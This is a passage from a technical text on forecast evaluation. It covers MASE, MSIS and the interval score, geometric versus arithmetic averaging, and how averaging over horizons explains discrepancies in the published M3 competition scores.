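With 24 observations, only 12 seasonal differences are available to average. If these were independent and normally distributed, the coefficient of variation of their mean absolute value would be about 0.22. The simulated value is probably higher because neighbouring months tend to deviate in the same direction, so the 12 differences contain less information than independent ones would. The shortest M3 monthly histories, at 48 months, give 36 seasonal differences. If the coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of differences, as it roughly is in the two simulations, it would be about 0.19 for this process.

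On the other seasonal process that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, the coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length from 24 to 200 observations. The trend in that process drifts over time, so a longer history does not necessarily bring the scale closer to a typical value. They conclude that the absolute level of MASE is imprecise in these cases. The ratio of two methods' MASE values on the same series is much less affected, because both methods share the scale.

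An unusually calm history causes a different problem, because it makes the scale small and so inflates the MASE. If each quarter of year 2 in the worked example had differed from year 1 by only 1, the scale would be 1, and the same errors in year 3 would give a MASE of 6.0 instead of 0.80. If the other 99 series in a set of 100 each scored 0.80, this one would raise the mean to 0.85, which could make a method lose a close comparison.

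A disturbance in the history has the opposite effect. If the level jumps by 100 in the middle of a 48-month history, the jump appears in 12 of the 36 seasonal differences but in only one of the 47 one-step differences. If nothing else changes, it adds about 33 to the seasonal scale and about 2 to the one-step scale. Large test-period errors then look small, particularly on the seasonal scale.

MASE has a long upper tail across real series. The table shows some of Häußer's results on the 2,400 monthly M4 series. An echo state network is a neural network in which most of the connections keep their random starting values and only the output layer is trained.

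| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 18.4 |
| Echo state network | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 13.8 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 12.5 |
| Naive2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 15.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 20.4 |

The mean is well above the median in every row. The echo state network is slightly better than exponential smoothing on the mean and slightly worse on the median, so which one ranks higher depends on how much weight the series with large errors get.

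A single series can decide such a comparison. Häußer trained the monthly network 30 times on another set of 2,400 series, changing only the random starting values. In 29 of the runs, the mean MASE was between 0.878 and 0.894. The other run had the worst mean, 0.907, because its MASE on one series was 60.4. Without that series, its mean would have been about 0.88, close to the best of the other runs. Its median MASE was typical of the 30 runs, and its mean sMAPE was the second lowest.

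The scale of each series is the same in every run, so a small scale cannot explain why this run did so much worse than the others. The forecast itself must have been very inaccurate. MASE has no upper limit, and this one forecast added 0.025 to the mean, about the difference between many competing methods. By contrast, one series can add at most 0.08 percentage points to an average sMAPE over 2,400 series. Whether MASE's sensitivity is a fault depends on the use. A planner who must act on every forecast would want to know that a method occasionally fails this badly.

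### Testing for equal accuracy

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE as suited to the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of whether two forecasts of a series are equally accurate. The test takes the difference between the two methods' losses in each period, averages these differences and divides the average by its estimated standard error. If the methods are equally accurate, the result is approximately standard normal in long samples, provided the differences have a finite mean and variance.

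Absolute scaled errors meet this condition whenever absolute errors do, because every error is divided by the same number. Percentage errors and errors divided by the naive forecast's error in the same period may not meet it, because their divisors can come arbitrarily close to zero and make the variance infinite.

Franses checked this with simulated data. Each series was the sum of two random influences of equal strength and a little noise, and each of two competing models used only one of the influences. The models forecast 1,000 values one step ahead, and Franses repeated the experiment 10,000 times. With squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors, the test statistic followed the normal distribution. With ordinary percentage errors, sMAPE and errors relative to the naive forecast, its distribution was far from normal.

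The argument shows that scaling does no harm, but on a single series it gives MASE no advantage over the plain mean absolute error. The scale divides both the average difference and its standard error, so it cancels and the test result doesn't change.

The evidence against sMAPE is also weaker than it looks. Franses ran the experiment with two sets of inputs, but the series fluctuates around zero in both, which is the worst case for any percentage error. The experiment also uses the 1993 version of sMAPE, which has no upper limit. The version now in common use has one, so its variance is always finite.

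The simulation also differs from M3 in that it has 1,000 one-step forecasts of one series, while M3 has 18 forecasts from a single starting date for each of 1,428 monthly series. In M3 the scale varies from series to series, so it doesn't cancel as it does in the simulation, and a few very small scales can make the average difference erratic.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, conclude that the way MASE is averaged over series favours the benchmark, which is the naive forecast. The overall MASE is an arithmetic mean of ratios. Each ratio is the method's mean absolute error on a series divided by the benchmark's. Suppose a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, which makes the method look worse than the benchmark although the two changes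 are equal in proportion.

They propose the average relative MAE, a geometric mean:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE of the method on series } i}{\text{MAE of the benchmark on series } i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of series and $n_i$ the number of forecasts for series $i$. Both errors come from the test period, so a value of 1 means that the method and the benchmark were equally accurate on average, in proportional terms. In the example with ratios of 0.5 and 2, the geometric mean is 1. Swapping the method and the benchmark inverts each ratio, and the geometric mean is still 1. The arithmetic mean would be 1.25 in both cases, so each method would appear worse than the other.

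This contradiction is an argument against interpreting MASE by comparing it with 1. It does not arise when we compare two methods by their mean MASEs, because the scale stays the same whichever method comes first. It is also not obvious that halving one error should cancel out doubling another. If the benchmark misses by 10 units on both series, the method misses by 5 and 20. Its errors total 25 units against the benchmark's 20, so a business whose costs are proportional to error pays 25% more, even though the two are equal by the geometric mean. The geometric mean suits questions about typical proportional improvement, while the arithmetic mean is better for total cost, as long as the scale fairly measures what an error costs on each series.

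The 2013 paper's second objection is that short series can have very small scales, which produce outliers. Simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues support this. This problem is less serious on the M3 monthly set, where every history has at least 48 values, than on the product sales that Davydenko and Fildes studied, whose histories varied widely in length.

Those sales came from a manufacturer of household and personal care goods and covered 412 products, with 6,882 monthly forecasts. Experts had adjusted 4,779 of the forecasts by hand, and the question was whether the adjustments helped.

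| Adjustments | MASE before | MASE after | Reduction in MASE | Improvement by AvgRelMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0% | 4% |
| Downward | 0.95 | 0.70 | 26% | 29% |
| All | 0.96 | 0.90 | 6% | 10% |

By both measures, the adjustments helped overall, and the downward ones helped far more than the upward ones. For the upward adjustments, MASE shows no change and the geometric mean shows a small gain. Davydenko and Fildes consider the MASE results too affected by outliers to support firm conclusions, but here the choice of average changed the measured size of the benefit more than the conclusion that the adjustments helped.

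The geometric mean also has weaknesses. If a method forecasts one series perfectly, its ratio for that series is zero, which makes the geometric mean across all series zero. A disastrous forecast, on the other hand, barely changes the geometric mean. If the MASE on one of 2,400 series rises from 1 to 60, the arithmetic mean rises by 0.025, while the geometric mean of the MASEs rises by less than 0.2%.

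With very few forecasts per series, the geometric mean also favours methods that are usually close but occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two sets of errors with the same variance, one with more extreme values. With one forecast per series, the method with the more extreme errors appeared 31% better. They found that this bias becomes negligible with more than about five forecasts per series. The M3 monthly series have 18 each, although errors from a single starting date tend to move together and so carry less information than 18 independent errors.

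## Scoring interval forecasts with MSIS

sMAPE and MASE assess only point forecasts. A shop deciding how much stock to hold also needs to know how far sales might plausibly rise above the point forecast, which the upper bound of an interval forecast indicates. Each interval has a nominal level, such as 80% or 95%, which is the stated probability that it will contain the actual value.

Suppose the method in the worked example comes with two alternative sets of intervals, both centred on its point forecasts.

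| Quarter | Actual value | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 106 to 118 | 102 to 122 |
| 2 | 130 | 128 to 142 | 124 to 146 |
| 3 | 165 | 147 to 163 | 143 to 167 |
| 4 | 120 | 117 to 135 | 113 to 139 |
| Coverage | | 75% | 100% |
| Mean width | | 15 | 23 |

The narrow set misses the third value by 2 and the wide set misses nothing.

### Coverage and width

Coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside the intervals, should be close to the nominal level. The intervals should also be narrow, because a range of 147 to 163 is more useful to a planner than a range of 0 to 1,000.

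Neither coverage nor width works as a score by itself. An interval from zero to a trillion always contains the actual value, while an interval of zero width is as narrow as possible but almost always misses it. Even coverage that exactly matches the nominal level is easy to fake. A forecaster can get 95% coverage by giving zero to a trillion in 19 periods out of 20 and an impossible value in the twentieth.

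Honest forecasters can also have the same coverage but differ in how much they know. *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables* (Gneiting, 2004) reports a simulation in which values came from a normal distribution whose mean changed from period to period. One forecaster knew the current mean, and the other knew only the long-run distribution. Both forecasters' 90% intervals had the correct coverage on average, but the first forecaster's were 3.29 wide and the second's 4.65. Gneiting therefore describes the goal as making forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them statistically consistent with the outcomes.

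Coverage is also a noisy measure on a short test. If misses are independent, well-calibrated 95% intervals contain all four values of a four-quarter test 81% of the time, and all 18 values of an M3 monthly test 40% of the time. The 75% and 100% in the table are therefore very weak evidence about calibration. Coverage over all 25,704 monthly forecasts is much more precise, but errors at different horizons can cancel. Intervals that are too wide at month 1 and too narrow at month 18 can still cover 95% of the values overall.

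Sometimes one method is better on both coverage and width. In simulations in *Probabilistic Seasonality* (Saad and Walker, 2026), a new method of seasonal adjustment did better on both than X-13, a program that government statistical agencies use, in most conditions. The two sets in the example are harder to rank because one is narrower but the other has no misses. Ranking them requires deciding how heavily to penalise misses relative to width.

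A simple scoring rule gives one point for each value covered and deducts an amount proportional to the interval's width. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that this rule fails when uncertainty is large. Suppose the deduction is 0.1 per unit of width and the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The correct 95% interval is 3.92 wide and scores 0.95 − 0.39 = 0.56 on average, while a single point, treated as an interval of zero width, scores 0. If the standard deviation rises to 3, the correct interval scores 0.95 − 1.18 = −0.23, less than the single point. The rule then favours forecasts that claim certainty when there is least reason to, which statisticians call Casella's paradox.

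### The interval score

The interval score avoids the paradox by charging for the distance of each miss. Let $L$ and $U$ be the bounds and let $\alpha$ be 1 minus the nominal level, so that $\alpha = 0.05$ for a 95% interval. The score for one forecast is

$$S_\alpha(L,U;Y) = (U-L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(L-Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y<L\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(Y-U)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y>U\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. An interval that contains the actual value scores its width. An interval that misses scores its width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the actual value to the nearer bound. Lower scores are better.

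MSIS is the mean of this score over the test period, divided by $Q$, the same scale that MASE uses:

$$\text{MSIS} = \frac{1}{Q}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} S_\alpha\left(L_{n+h},U_{n+h};Y_{n+h}\right)$$

At the 95% level, each unit of a miss adds a penalty of $2/0.05 = 40$. The narrow set misses by 2 in one of the four quarters, so its average penalty is 80 / 4 = 20. Adding the mean width of 15 gives 35, and dividing by the seasonal scale of 7.5 gives an MSIS of 4.67. The wide set has no penalty and scores 23 / 7.5 = 3.07. At the 80% level, each unit adds a penalty of only 10, so the narrow set has the lower MSIS.

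| Nominal level | Cost per unit missed | Narrow set: width + penalty | Narrow set: MSIS | Wide set: MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 15 + 5 | 2.67 | 3.07 |
| 95% | 40 | 15 + 20 | 4.67 | 3.07 |

The two sets tie at a level of 87.5%. Below it, the 8 units of extra width cost more than the miss they prevent.

Winkler published the interval score in 1972, and related work on scoring intervals goes back at least to 1968. Gneiting and Raftery made the score widely known in 2007 through their general theory of scores that reward honest forecasts. In December 2017, a few weeks before M4 opened, Hyndman (2017) announced in *M4 Forecasting Competition update* a prize for 95% intervals, to be judged by a scaled version of the score. M4 was the first M competition to evaluate intervals, according to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) in *The M4 Competition*. The organisers also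 published the absolute difference between each method's coverage and 0.95, as the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page explains.

That difference and the interval score can rank forecasts differently, as they do in Gneiting's study of wind at a site on the Oregon–Washington border. The study compared two models for forecasting hourly average wind speed two hours ahead. One was an autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values of the same series. The other also used measurements from nearby sites and switched between weather regimes. The table gives the results for their 90% intervals in July 2003, in metres per second. Gneiting multiplied the interval score by $2\alpha$, but the table shows it in the usual form, without that factor. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

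| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score | Mean penalty | Mean distance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 89.2% | 6.21 | 8.85 | 2.64 | 1.2 |
| Regime-switching | 86.7% | 5.14 | 7.05 | 1.91 | 0.7 |

The autoregressive model's coverage is closer to 90%, but the regime-switching model has the better score. Its intervals are narrower, and although it misses more often, its misses are so much smaller that its total penalty is also lower. Coverage counts all misses equally, whatever their size. It is still worth reporting alongside the score, because the regime-switching model's 86.7% coverage shows that its intervals were somewhat too narrow, which the score alone would not show.

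### Why honest bounds score best

A forecaster who knows the distribution of the outcome gets the lowest expected interval score by reporting the bounds that leave a probability of $\alpha/2$ on each side. To see why, write the expected score for a continuous distribution with a finite mean:

$$E[S_\alpha] = U - L + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,E\left[\max(L-Y,0)\right] + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,E\left[\max(Y-U,0)\right]$$

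Raising $U$ by a small amount always adds that amount to the width. It also shortens the miss by the same amount whenever the actual value lies above $U$, which saves $2/\alpha$ times as much. The derivative with respect to $U$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial E[S_\alpha]}{\partial U} = 1 - \frac{2}{\alpha}\,P(Y>U),$$

which is zero when $P(Y>U) = \alpha/2$. As $U$ rises, $P(Y>U)$ falls or stays the same, so the derivative can only go from negative to positive and the point is a minimum. The derivative with respect to $L$ is $-1 + (2/\alpha)P(Y<L)$, which gives $P(Y<L) = \alpha/2$ in the same way. Together the bounds leave out a probability of $\alpha$, so the interval has exactly its nominal coverage. For a 95% interval, the best bounds leave 2.5% on each side.

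The next table shows how much worse a forecaster scores by reporting an interval other than the one they believe. The outcome is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the nominal level is 95%, and the forecaster centres the interval correctly but can choose any half-width.

| Half-width | True coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 68.3% | 2.00 | 6.67 | 8.67 |
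| 1.50 | 86.6% | 3.00 | 2.34 | 5.34 |
| 1.96 | 95.0% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |
| 2.50 | 98.8% | 5.00 | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| 3.00 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.03 | 6.03 |

An interval that is too narrow raises the expected score far more than one that is too wide by the same amount. A half-width of 1 nearly doubles the expected score, while a half-width of 3 raises it by less than a third. At the 95% level, a forecaster who is unsure of the spread therefore does better to err on the wide side. Many statistical models don't account for the uncertainty in their estimated parameters, which tends to make their intervals too narrow, and MSIS at 95% penalizes that error more heavily.

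Other formulas also reward honest bounds, such as one that applies the same kind of penalty to the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that two further requirements leave only Winkler's score and its multiples, apart from terms that do not depend on the forecast. The score must treat misses above and below alike, and it must not change when someone adds a constant to the bounds and the outcome. They reach the same result if the second requirement is instead that a change of unit multiplies the score, provided the score is also differentiable. Dividing by $Q$ works because a change of unit multiplies Winkler's score and $Q$ by the same factor.

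### The score as two quantile losses

The best bounds are quantiles of the distribution. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that the outcome falls below with probability $\tau$, so a 95% interval runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile. Forecasters usually score a single quantile forecast $q$ with the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss:

$$\rho_\tau(q,Y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(Y-q) & \text{if } Y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-Y) & \text{if } Y < q \end{cases}$$

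For the 0.975 quantile, an outcome above the forecast costs 0.975 per unit and an outcome below it costs 0.025 per unit. The interval score is the sum of the losses of its two bounds, multiplied by $2/\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha(L,U;Y) = \frac{2}{\alpha}\left[\rho_{\alpha/2}(L,Y) + \rho_{1-\alpha/2}(U,Y)\right]$$

If the outcome is inside the interval, the losses are $(\alpha/2)(Y-L)$ and $(\alpha/2)(U-Y)$. They add up to $(\alpha/2)(U-L)$, and multiplying by $2/\alpha$ leaves the width. If the outcome is above $U$, the sum is

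$$\frac{\alpha}{2}(Y-L) + \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)(Y-U) = \frac{\alpha}{2}(U-L) + (Y-U),$$

which becomes the width plus $(2/\alpha)(Y-U)$. The case below $L$ is the mirror image. In the third quarter of the example, the narrow set's bounds are 147 and 163 and the actual value is 165. At the 95% level, the losses are 0.025 × 18 = 0.45 and 0.975 × 2 = 1.95. Their sum, 2.40, times 40 is 96, the same as the width of 16 plus the penalty of 80.

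This split is useful when only one bound matters. In *Déjà vu*, a study of a forecasting method that uses the M1 and M3 data, Kang, Spiliotis and colleagues (2020) value better estimates of uncertainty because they allow higher customer service levels. A shop that wants to avoid running out of stock needs a good upper bound. In the example, the upper bounds account for 77% of the narrow set's score at the 95% level. A method with poor lower bounds and excellent upper ones could have a mediocre MSIS and still be the right choice for that shop, so the shop would do better to compare upper-quantile losses.

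The split also connects MSIS to MASE. As the nominal level falls towards zero, the best interval shrinks to the median. At a level of zero, $\alpha$ is 1 and both bounds equal the point forecast, so the score is twice the absolute error and MSIS is twice MASE. Treating the example's point forecasts as 95% intervals of zero width would give an MSIS of 40 times the MASE, or 32.

### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

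The interval score rewards equal-tailed intervals, which leave the same probability on each side. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the equal-tailed interval is also the shortest one with the required coverage. For a skewed distribution, a shorter interval with the same coverage usually exists, but it can score worse than the equal-tailed one.

Askanazi and colleagues give an example of intervals with a nominal level of 75% for a quantity between 0 and 1 that is most likely to be close to 0 (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10). The first interval in the table is the shortest with 75% coverage. They made the second by moving both bounds of the equal-tailed interval upwards. The third is the correct equal-tailed interval, calculated from the same distribution.

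| Interval | Length | True coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Shifted equal-tailed | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |
| Correct equal-tailed | 0.17 | 75% | 0.26 |

The shifted interval is longer than the shortest one and has the wrong coverage, yet it gets a better score. To three decimals, the correct equal-tailed interval is still the best, at 0.255 against 0.262. The shortest interval does worse because it starts at 0 and leaves all of its 25% of misses on the upper side, where the distribution has a long tail and misses are large.

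In general, no score favours the shortest interval. Brehmer and Gneiting explain the difficulty with two distributions. In the first, the outcome has an 80% chance of lying between 0 and 1, evenly spread, and a 20% chance of lying between 2 and 5. In the second, the 80% is evenly spread between 0 and 2 and the rest is unchanged. The shortest 80% intervals are 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, respectively. If the outcome comes from the first distribution with probability 99.9% and from the second with probability 0.1%, the interval from 0 to 1 contains slightly less than 80%, so the shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2.

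A score that rewarded the shortest interval would have to rate 0 better than 1 by some margin under the first distribution. The expected score under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under the two distributions. If the second distribution's weight is small enough, the score still wrongly rates 0 better than 1 under the mixture. Brehmer and Gneiting extended the result to other broad classes, including single-peaked distributions of counts. They left open whether a suitable score exists for narrower classes, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

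Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to publish complete probability distributions, for which good scores exist, instead of intervals. Their objection to intervals is strongest when a tester doesn't know how the forecasters chose the bounds. It is weaker in a contest such as M4, where the organisers announced the score beforehand and entrants could work out that the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles would give the best expected score. Most methods also build their intervals from quantiles. A user who wants the shortest interval should not choose a method by MSIS if the series is strongly skewed.

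When the outcome is a count, several intervals can be equally good. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At the 80% level, the intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. Coverage above the nominal level therefore does not prove that a forecast of counts is bad. This matters more for slow-moving stock than for most of the M3 monthly series.

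### Different levels and single misses

MSIS values at different nominal levels are not comparable. If the outcome is normal and the intervals are calibrated, the expected interval score is 3.51 standard deviations at the 80% level, 4.68 at 95% and 5.78 at 99%. A method with an MSIS of 4 at the 80% level may therefore be worse than one with an MSIS of 5 at the 95% level. As the worked example shows, even the ranking of two fixed sets of intervals can depend on the level. In practice a method would widen its intervals for the higher level, so its performance at 80% is only a partial guide to its performance at 95%.

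A single miss can dominate the score of a series. The narrow set missed the third quarter by 2 units. If that quarter's actual value had been 163 instead of 165, the interval would have contained it and the set's MSIS would have fallen from 4.67 to 2.00, well below the wide set's 3.07. On an M3 monthly series, if one month's actual value lies outside the 95% interval by an amount equal to the scale, the miss adds 40 / 18, or about 2.2, to the MSIS. Moving a point forecast the same amount further from the actual value adds only 1 / 18, or about 0.06, to the MASE.

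Calibrated 95% intervals produce on average only 0.9 misses in 18 months, so the penalty for any one series depends on very few misses. The penalty also has no upper limit. If the level of a series jumps soon after the cut and stays there, most of the 18 intervals may miss by a wide margin. A small or unstable scale then magnifies the result, as it does with MASE.

A lower confidence level makes the score less erratic because there are more misses and each carries a smaller penalty. But it also tests a different part of the forecast. Someone who needs protection against rare outcomes learns little from 80% intervals, which are designed to miss one time in five.

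### Models that forecast only some quantiles

Some pre-trained models don't let the user choose the interval's level. TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released in August 2026, outputs nine quantiles for each future period, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that its widest interval is therefore at the 80% level, so a tester cannot score it on the 95% intervals used in M4. Assuming a normal distribution, one could multiply the interval's width by about 1.53 to reach the 95% level, but the score would then depend partly on that assumption.

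Ebrahim and colleagues instead average the quantile losses over all nine percentiles and divide by the MASE scale. They report the coverage and width of the 60% and 80% intervals separately. The nine percentiles form four intervals around the median, much like the four intervals and the median that M5 requested according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page. If the point forecast is the median, the identity for the interval score turns their scaled pinball loss (SPL) into a weighted sum of familiar scores:

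$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{9}\left(0.5\,\text{MASE} + 0.4\,\text{MSIS}_{20\%} + 0.3\,\text{MSIS}_{40\%} + 0.2\,\text{MSIS}_{60\%} + 0.1\,\text{MSIS}_{80\%}\right)$$

When the outcome is normally distributed and the forecast quantiles are correct, the 80% interval contributes only about an eighth of the total. The average therefore mostly measures how well a model forecasts the middle of the distribution, and a model with poor outer quantiles can still score well. MSIS at the 80% level tests those quantiles more directly. To compare such a model with methods that produce 95% intervals, a tester needs those methods' 80% intervals, because their published 95% scores cannot be converted.

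## Averaging errors over horizons and series

Each method in M3 produced 37,014 forecasts, and a comparison usually reduces their errors to a single number. How the tester averages the errors affects that number and occasionally the ranking of the methods.

### Rows, columns and cells

The results of one method can be arranged in a table with a row for each series and a column for each horizon. Each cell contains the score of one forecast, which is the percentage term for sMAPE, the absolute error divided by the scale for MASE, and the interval score divided by the scale for MSIS. Averaging down a column gives the error at one horizon, such as three months ahead, and averaging along a row gives the score of one series. To get one number for the whole table, the tester can average the row averages, the column averages or all the cells.

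Here is such a table for two invented series, one of which has only two forecasts.

| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 10 | 20 | | | 15 |
| Series B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Column average | 7 | 13 | 8 | 10 | |

The row averages have a mean of 11.0, the column averages 9.5 and the six cells 9.7. The first and last of these are the two that matter most in practice. Let $s_{ih}$ be the score for series $i$ at horizon $h$, $H_i$ the number of forecasts for series $i$ and $N$ the number of series. Then

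$$\text{per-series average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i}s_{ih}, \qquad \text{pooled average} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{h}s_{ih}}{\sum_i H_i}.$$

The per-series average gives every series the same weight. In the pooled average, a series with a long test period counts for more because every forecast has the same weight.

The column average in the example falls from 13 at horizon 2 to 8 at horizon 3, although the forecasts for series B get worse. It falls only because series A, which is harder to forecast, has ended.

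The full M3 collection has the same uneven shape. Bergmeir and Hyndman's *M3Forecast*, the Mcomp documentation for the entrants' forecasts, describes a table with 18 columns for each method and missing values wherever a series has fewer forecasts. Nearly a third of the cells are empty. The yearly series stop at horizon 6 and the quarterly and other series at horizon 8, so only the monthly series have forecasts from horizon 9 onwards.

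Averaging over different series at different horizons distorts the published errors by horizon, which *ATA method* (Yapar, Taylan Selamlar and colleagues, 2019) reprints. Over all series, the sMAPE of Theta, a method equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with a trend added, is 13.9% at horizon 6 and 12.0% at horizon 8. It falls because the yearly series, on which Theta's error at horizon 6 is 23.6%, have dropped out by horizon 8. On the monthly series alone, its error rises from 12.2% to 12.7%.

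All 1,428 monthly series have 18 forecasts, and sMAPE, MASE and MSIS are plain means of the scores in the cells, so the three ways of averaging give the same result for these measures within the monthly set. RMSE generally depends on the way of averaging, because the average of several square roots usually differs from the square root of the average.

### M3's cumulative averages

The M3 tables give the error at ten selected horizons and cumulative averages over horizons 1–4, 1–6 and so on up to 1–18. The next table shows the cumulative averages on the monthly series for six of the entrants that Yapar and colleagues list. ForecastPro and ForecastX are commercial programs, B-J automatic chooses Box–Jenkins models without an analyst, and RBF (rule-based forecasting) combines simple methods using rules drawn from experts.

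| sMAPE, monthly series | 1–4 | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–12 | 1–15 | 1–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 11.54 | 11.75 | 12.09 | 12.48 | 13.09 | 13.83 |
| ForecastPro | 11.72 | 11.78 | 12.02 | 12.43 | 13.07 | 13.85 |
| ForecastX | 12.32 | 12.28 | 12.44 | 12.81 | 13.58 | 14.44 |
| RBF | 13.49 | 13.14 | 13.36 | 13.64 | 14.19 | 14.76 |
| B-J automatic | 12.78 | 12.70 | 12.86 | 13.19 | 13.95 | 14.80 |
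| Naive2 | 15.30 | 15.08 | 15.26 | 15.55 | 16.16 | 16.89 |

Theta leads over the first 4 and 6 months, ForecastPro over the first 8, 12 and 15, and Theta again over all 18. The two are so close that these changes matter little in practice, but the lead can also change when the differences are larger. For example, method P leads method Q over the first 6 months but trails it over all 18 if P has a MASE of 0.5 in each of months 1 to 6 and 1.1 in each of months 7 to 18, while Q has 0.6 and 1.0.

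| Months averaged | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 1–12 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1–18 | 0.900 | 0.867 |

P has the lower average error over 6 months, the methods tie over 12, and Q has the lower average error over 18. All three results are correct, but the 12-month tie doesn't help users who need forecasts for a particular horizon. A shop that orders stock three months ahead should prefer P, and a company planning a factory's output for the year after next should prefer Q.

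Cumulative averages also make such crossovers hard to see, because the early months stay in every average. The 1–15 and 1–18 columns have 15 months in common, so they can hardly disagree. A reader can separate the later months by multiplying each average by its number of months and subtracting. For Theta, months 13 to 18 have an average error of

$$\frac{18 \times 13.83 - 12 \times 12.48}{6} \approx 16.5\%.$$

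The same calculation for the other methods gives the middle columns of this table. The columns for months 1 and 18 are the published figures.

| sMAPE, monthly series | Month 1 | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 11.2 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| ForecastPro | 11.5 | 11.8 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| ForecastX | 11.6 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 18.7 |
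| RBF | 13.7 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| B-J automatic | 12.3 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| Naive2 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.7 |

RBF and B-J automatic have almost the same average error over the full 18 months, at 14.76% and 14.80%, but RBF is less accurate in the first year and a full percentage point better in the last six months. In month 1, only Naive2 has a higher error than RBF, but in month 18 RBF has the lowest error of the six methods.

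The errors do not rise steadily with the horizon. All six methods have a lower error in month 2 than in month 1, and a higher error in month 4 than in month 5 (17.0% against 14.9% for Naive2). This may be because each series is cut only once. If many of the histories end in the same calendar month, most of the month 4 forecasts are also for a single calendar month, and the month 4 errors rise if that calendar month is hard to forecast. A rolling origin would separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the calendar.

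### Published and recalculated M3 scores

The M3 organisers published an average sMAPE of 13.01% for Theta over all 3,003 series. Rob Hyndman recalculated it from the stored forecasts and got 12.76%. Smyl and colleagues also get 12.76%. Hyndman's figures for most other methods were slightly below the published ones too, and he wrote that he did not know why. Switching to another version of the sMAPE formula did not reproduce the published scores.

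A more likely explanation is that the organisers pooled all 37,014 forecasts, while Hyndman averaged the scores of the 3,003 series. Pooling gives the monthly series much more weight.

| Interval | Share of series | Share of forecasts | Published Theta | Theta in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21.5% | 10.5% | 16.90 | 16.75 |
| Quarterly | 25.2% | 16.3% | 8.96 | 9.20 |
| Monthly | 47.6% | 69.4% | 13.83 | 13.86 |
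| Other | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 4.92 |
| Per-series average | | | 12.72 | 12.79 |
| Pooled average | | | 13.00 | 13.06 |

The last column shows Smyl and colleagues' results with the version of Theta in R's forecast package. They report 12.79% over all series, which matches the per-series average. Changing only the weights would raise this to 13.06%, an increase about as large as the gap in Hyndman's figures.

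The published M3 tables give averages for each group as well as for all series, so it is possible to check whether the organisers pooled the forecasts. If they did, weighting the group averages by the number of forecasts in each group should reproduce the published total. The second column of the next table comes from the tables that Yapar and colleagues reprint, where Theta's total is 13.00% rather than 13.01%. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the group averages in the same tables.

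| Method | Published total | Groups weighted by forecasts | Groups weighted by series | Hyndman's recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.00 | 13.00 | 12.72 | 12.76 |
| ForecastPro | 13.18 | 13.18 | 12.99 | 13.06 |
| ForecastX | 13.48 | 13.48 | 13.08 | 13.09 |
| B-J automatic | 13.99 | 14.00 | 13.72 | 13.72 |

The published totals match the pooled averages to within 0.01. The same holds for the other four M3 entrants that Yapar and colleagues list, including Naive2. This close agreement across eight methods is strong evidence of pooling, though it is inferred from the arithmetic, not stated by the organisers.

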